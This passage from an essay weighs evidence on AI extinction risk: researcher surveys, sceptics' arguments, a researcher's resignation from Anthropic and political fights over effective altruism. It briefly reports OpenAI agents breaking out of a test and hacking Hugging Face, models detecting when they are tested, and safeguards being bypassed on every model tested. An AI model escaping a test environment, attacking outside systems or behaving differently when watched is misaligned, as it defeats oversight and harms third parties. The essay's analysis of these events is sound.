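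The UK AI Security Institute, which provides the review's secretariat, also gathers its own evidence. It is part of the British government and can test models before their release. By the end of 2025 its staff had found a way around the safeguards of every model they had tested. The institute has always had ties to the AI safety community. In 2023 its forerunner partnered with the Center for AI Safety and the team that became METR, and Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist before leading Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. But its staff are free to reject the community's conclusions. Summerfield and colleagues, who also work there, compared research on AI scheming with the failed attempts to teach apes language.

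Bengio chairs the international review and the institute helps to produce it, so they count as more than one independent source but fewer than three.

### What thousands of AI researchers answered

A survey can reach people with no connection to the rationalist community. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. The team chose people by where they had published, so they didn't have to be concerned about AI to be included.

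The people asking the questions were closer to the community than the respondents were. Four of the seven authors worked at AI Impacts, the Berkeley group behind the 2022 survey. AI Impacts began at MIRI and had received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The authors chose the questions and wrote the summary, but the answers came from the respondents.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome. The median chance respondents gave of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

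Those medians match the ones from 2022. The earlier survey came out before ChatGPT and before the public letters of 2023 made AI extinction a familiar idea, so that publicity can't have caused the researchers' concern. Some of them may have picked up the idea from Bostrom or Yudkowsky years before, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

About 15% of the people invited took part, and at least 38% of those put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6% (0.15 × 0.38), if none of the people who didn't take part would have said the same, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much.

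The answers about timing were also very sensitive to wording.

| What the researchers had to estimate | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| When machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (50% chance) | 2047 |
| When machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people (50% chance) | 2116 |
| Tasks again, when the question fixed the probabilities and asked for years | 17 years away |
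| Tasks again, when the question fixed the years and asked for probabilities | 34 years away |

The first two rows are about 70 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues admit that they can't explain the gap. They also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

One of the forecasts has already failed. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified it in November 2026, about three years after the survey. AI researchers as a group have therefore underestimated the pace of progress, as did the forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

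The survey is good evidence that AI researchers in general take the risk of extinction seriously and want more research on reducing risks from AI. It does not provide a reliable estimate of the probability of extinction, and it contradicts the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, since most of the researchers expect AI to do more good than harm.

### What informed sceptics dispute

Sceptical witnesses count too. If two equally good and independent sceptics each divided the odds by three, the 21% in the first example would fall back to 3%.

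LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a grasp of the physical world. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it harder to believe that such models are close to their limits, though proving theorems is little evidence that they understand the physical world. He has also long argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine will have no such wish unless someone builds it in. Hinton's point about subgoals is a direct reply, because a system with no instinct for power could still seek control as a means to some harmless aim. Researchers can test what AI systems do when control would help them, so experiments may eventually settle this disagreement.

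Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, objects to a different step. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) traces the movement's fear of AGI to two of Bostrom's ideas, that a mind of any intelligence can have any goal and that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, leads a mind to seize resources. Goertzel has argued for years that intelligence and goals develop together in real minds, so what is possible in principle is a poor guide to what engineers will build. Even if he is right about most minds, one powerful exception would be enough for the warning to hold.

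Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on what an AI would want. They argue that intelligence gives a system power only if people connect it to things that matter, and that organisations do this slowly and can keep checks in place. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had similar doubts. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which fits this view poorly because nobody had meant to connect them to that company's systems. But people did discover the hack and respond to it.

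Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models. Goertzel is trying to build AGI and was previously director of research at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), so he is arguing with former colleagues. Jensen Huang, who has called talk of armageddon irresponsible, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

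Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

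One of the two employees was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and gave the estimate of more than 10% discussed earlier. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This admission deserves more weight than his estimate of the chance of extinction, which nobody is in a good position to know. He is well placed to know Anthropic's plans, and the admission embarrasses his employer. However, he worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so his general view of the danger doesn't come from outside the community.

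Jacob Coxon's case isn't evidence of agreement from outside these organisations either. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile, says he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later moved in London's rationalist circles. He lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and events venue whose other residents included Logan Graham, who now runs national security testing at Anthropic. During a walk in Berkeley, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project encouraged him to resign.

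Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in August with a similar warning. He and Coxon had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. A newspaper could accurately report that two insiders had resigned in alarm within weeks of each other, and its readers would probably assume that the two had never met.

### What his history shows

Goertzel says Coxon feared AGI long before he worked on it, took a job in the industry, and chose when to speak out. He thinks most people mistook Coxon for a programmer who became frightened after looking closely at his own work. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours used to advise people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. He also reports that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving. That figure comes from the Capital Research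 Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and Goertzel calls it "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

The history matters because it changes how much the resignation reveals about conditions inside the companies. Suppose an engineer with no previous worries would resign in public with a probability of 5% if there were something alarming to see and 0.5% if there weren't. The resignation multiplies the odds that there is something alarming by ten. An engineer who was worried from the start might resign with a probability of 30% in the first case and 20% in the second, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. For someone who began at 20%, the first resignation raises the probability to 71%, and the second to 27%. (All these figures are invented.)

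Coxon's account suggests that the smaller number is closer to correct. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He did report some direct observations, such as models that detect when someone is testing them. But his warning is mainly an argument about competition, which anyone can assess without trusting him. He also rejects the label of whistleblower, saying that he only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

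Goertzel's theory of a planned infiltration is weaker than his account of the ties. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, which someone trying to slow AI down would be unlikely to do. By his own account, he watched safety staff leave OpenAI without much alarm and assumed that governments would act if they had to. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face hack in July and METR's finding in August that it was worse than people had understood. Goertzel accepts that the fear "seems heartfelt".

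### What his shares show

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff must stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. His departure is evidence against the common suspicion that people warn of doom to make a product look powerful, because people seldom give up shares in a company that is about to go public for a belief they don't hold.

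But sincere people are often wrong, including the members of doomsday sects who gave away their houses. Coxon's decision to forgo the shares should make readers more confident that he means what he says, but it shouldn't change their estimate of the danger much.

Coxon reportedly still owns shares in OpenAI, so his remark about having nothing to gain was true of Anthropic but didn't cover everything he owned. The shares could bias him in either direction, because he benefits if frightening talk attracts investors and loses if it brings regulation or a pause. He criticised OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic, which is some evidence that the shares didn't shape the warning. He also has a career to gain. Goertzel notes that Coxon hopes to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, and reaching 100 million readers helps him start.

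### Claims of a coordinated campaign

Elon Musk, replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, called the affair a "psy op" (psychological operation) and wrote that the groundwork had been "prepared for a long time". According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), Thayer argued that people known for warning about AI spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, that many of them share funders, and that two of those funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the posts appeared so close to the most radical AI bill yet.

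Musk has conflicting interests. He owns a competitor of Anthropic, but IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from his company SpaceX, so he could lose a lot of money if regulators slowed Anthropic down. He himself signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.

The longest version of the charge is Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. It starts with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has a real tie to effective altruism, having had an EA Forum account since 2015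 and been a director at Longview Philanthropy, an effective-altruist grantmaker. The evidence about the other leader, Steven Adler, is thinner. He worked for an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls an effective altruist but who is better known for wanting technology to advance faster. Wang also notes that the two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack had taken donations from Anthropic.

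*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on a conservative forum, repeats a more specific allegation from Pirate Wires, a technology publication. Unnamed sources said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had booked interviews for MIRI's Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Nobody has confirmed these claims. If they are true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which would be a good reason to trust him less on matters where they have only his word.

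The evidence shows that people who already agreed knew each other, shared funders and helped to spread a message, as campaigners for most causes do. It doesn't show that 1,300 employees signed a letter they didn't believe. Organisers also couldn't have staged the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed against its own interest.

Some critics think the companies are behind the alarm. They argue that fear leads to regulation, which makes it too expensive for newcomers to compete with the firms that helped to write it. Dario Amodei published an essay in September asking the leading companies to slow down and the government to provide guardrails and legal protection. In *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, a column on a conservative site, Pinsker (2026) treats this as a bid to become a protected cartel. The theory is plausible for an expensive licence, which would burden a small company more than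 Anthropic, but not for Sanders's ban on superintelligence, which would hit the leading companies hardest. It also doesn't explain the views of Hinton or of the thousands of researchers in the survey, most of whom would gain nothing from a cartel.

### The government's attack on effective altruism

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that senior US officials were attacking effective altruism by name a week after Coxon's posts. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a social media effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

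The officials had several reasons. Forlini reports that the administration fears losing ground to China if it regulates AI, and fears that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained more narrowly that Anthropic, which had tried to limit what the armed forces could do with Claude, was using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Effective altruists are also convenient political opponents, because about 70% of them lean left and some have argued for open borders.

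Some of these are serious reasons to oppose a slowdown. If China kept going while the United States stopped, the world might be no safer and the United States would be weaker. People who want a slowdown usually answer that it has to be international, which is why Coxon spoke of global coordination. President Trump quickly rejected that idea and said that a capable president was enough of a guardrail. But the drawbacks of slowing down have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and neither do a movement's views on immigration. An official could believe the risk is 10% and still think racing China is the better choice, and saying so openly would be more honest than attacking the people who gave the estimate.

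The movement also has critics on the left. In the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite took it up because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. Critics on the right accuse effective altruists of sabotaging American business rather than serving its owners. Both accusations could be partly true, since the movement includes Anthropic investors and people who want to shut Anthropic down.

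The most careful outsider may be the journalist who wrote *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* for Talking Points Memo. The writer admits to lacking the technical background to judge AI risk, calls the popular versions of these communities' ideas "absurd and nonsensical", and is troubled that so many of the people warning about AI hold them, but refuses to conclude from this that AI is fine. The writer also complains that rationalists worry about extinction in the very distant future. That complaint doesn't apply to the present dispute, because Coxon and Hubinger are talking about the next ten years.

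### Public opinion

Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Most people learn about the risk from news reports and posts like Coxon's, so the poll doesn't independently corroborate the experts. It does show that the concern has spread far beyond the movement the officials were attacking, which has only thousands of members.

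Forlini also reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the government's campaign began. This doesn't show that the campaign backfired, because in the same few weeks the public heard Coxon's warning and the heads of rival AI companies calling for a slowdown. Either could have alarmed people more than any meme reassured them.

Concern about AI also does not measure trust in the people who warn about it. The writer at Talking Points Memo, for example, fears AI and distrusts effective altruists. No published poll appears to have asked the same people before and after September 2026 whether they trusted organisations such as METR or MIRI, so there is no good evidence that the attacks changed anyone's trust in them. A polling company could find out by showing people a warning about AI, telling half of them that effective altruists funded the research behind it, and comparing how many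 in each half believed the warning.
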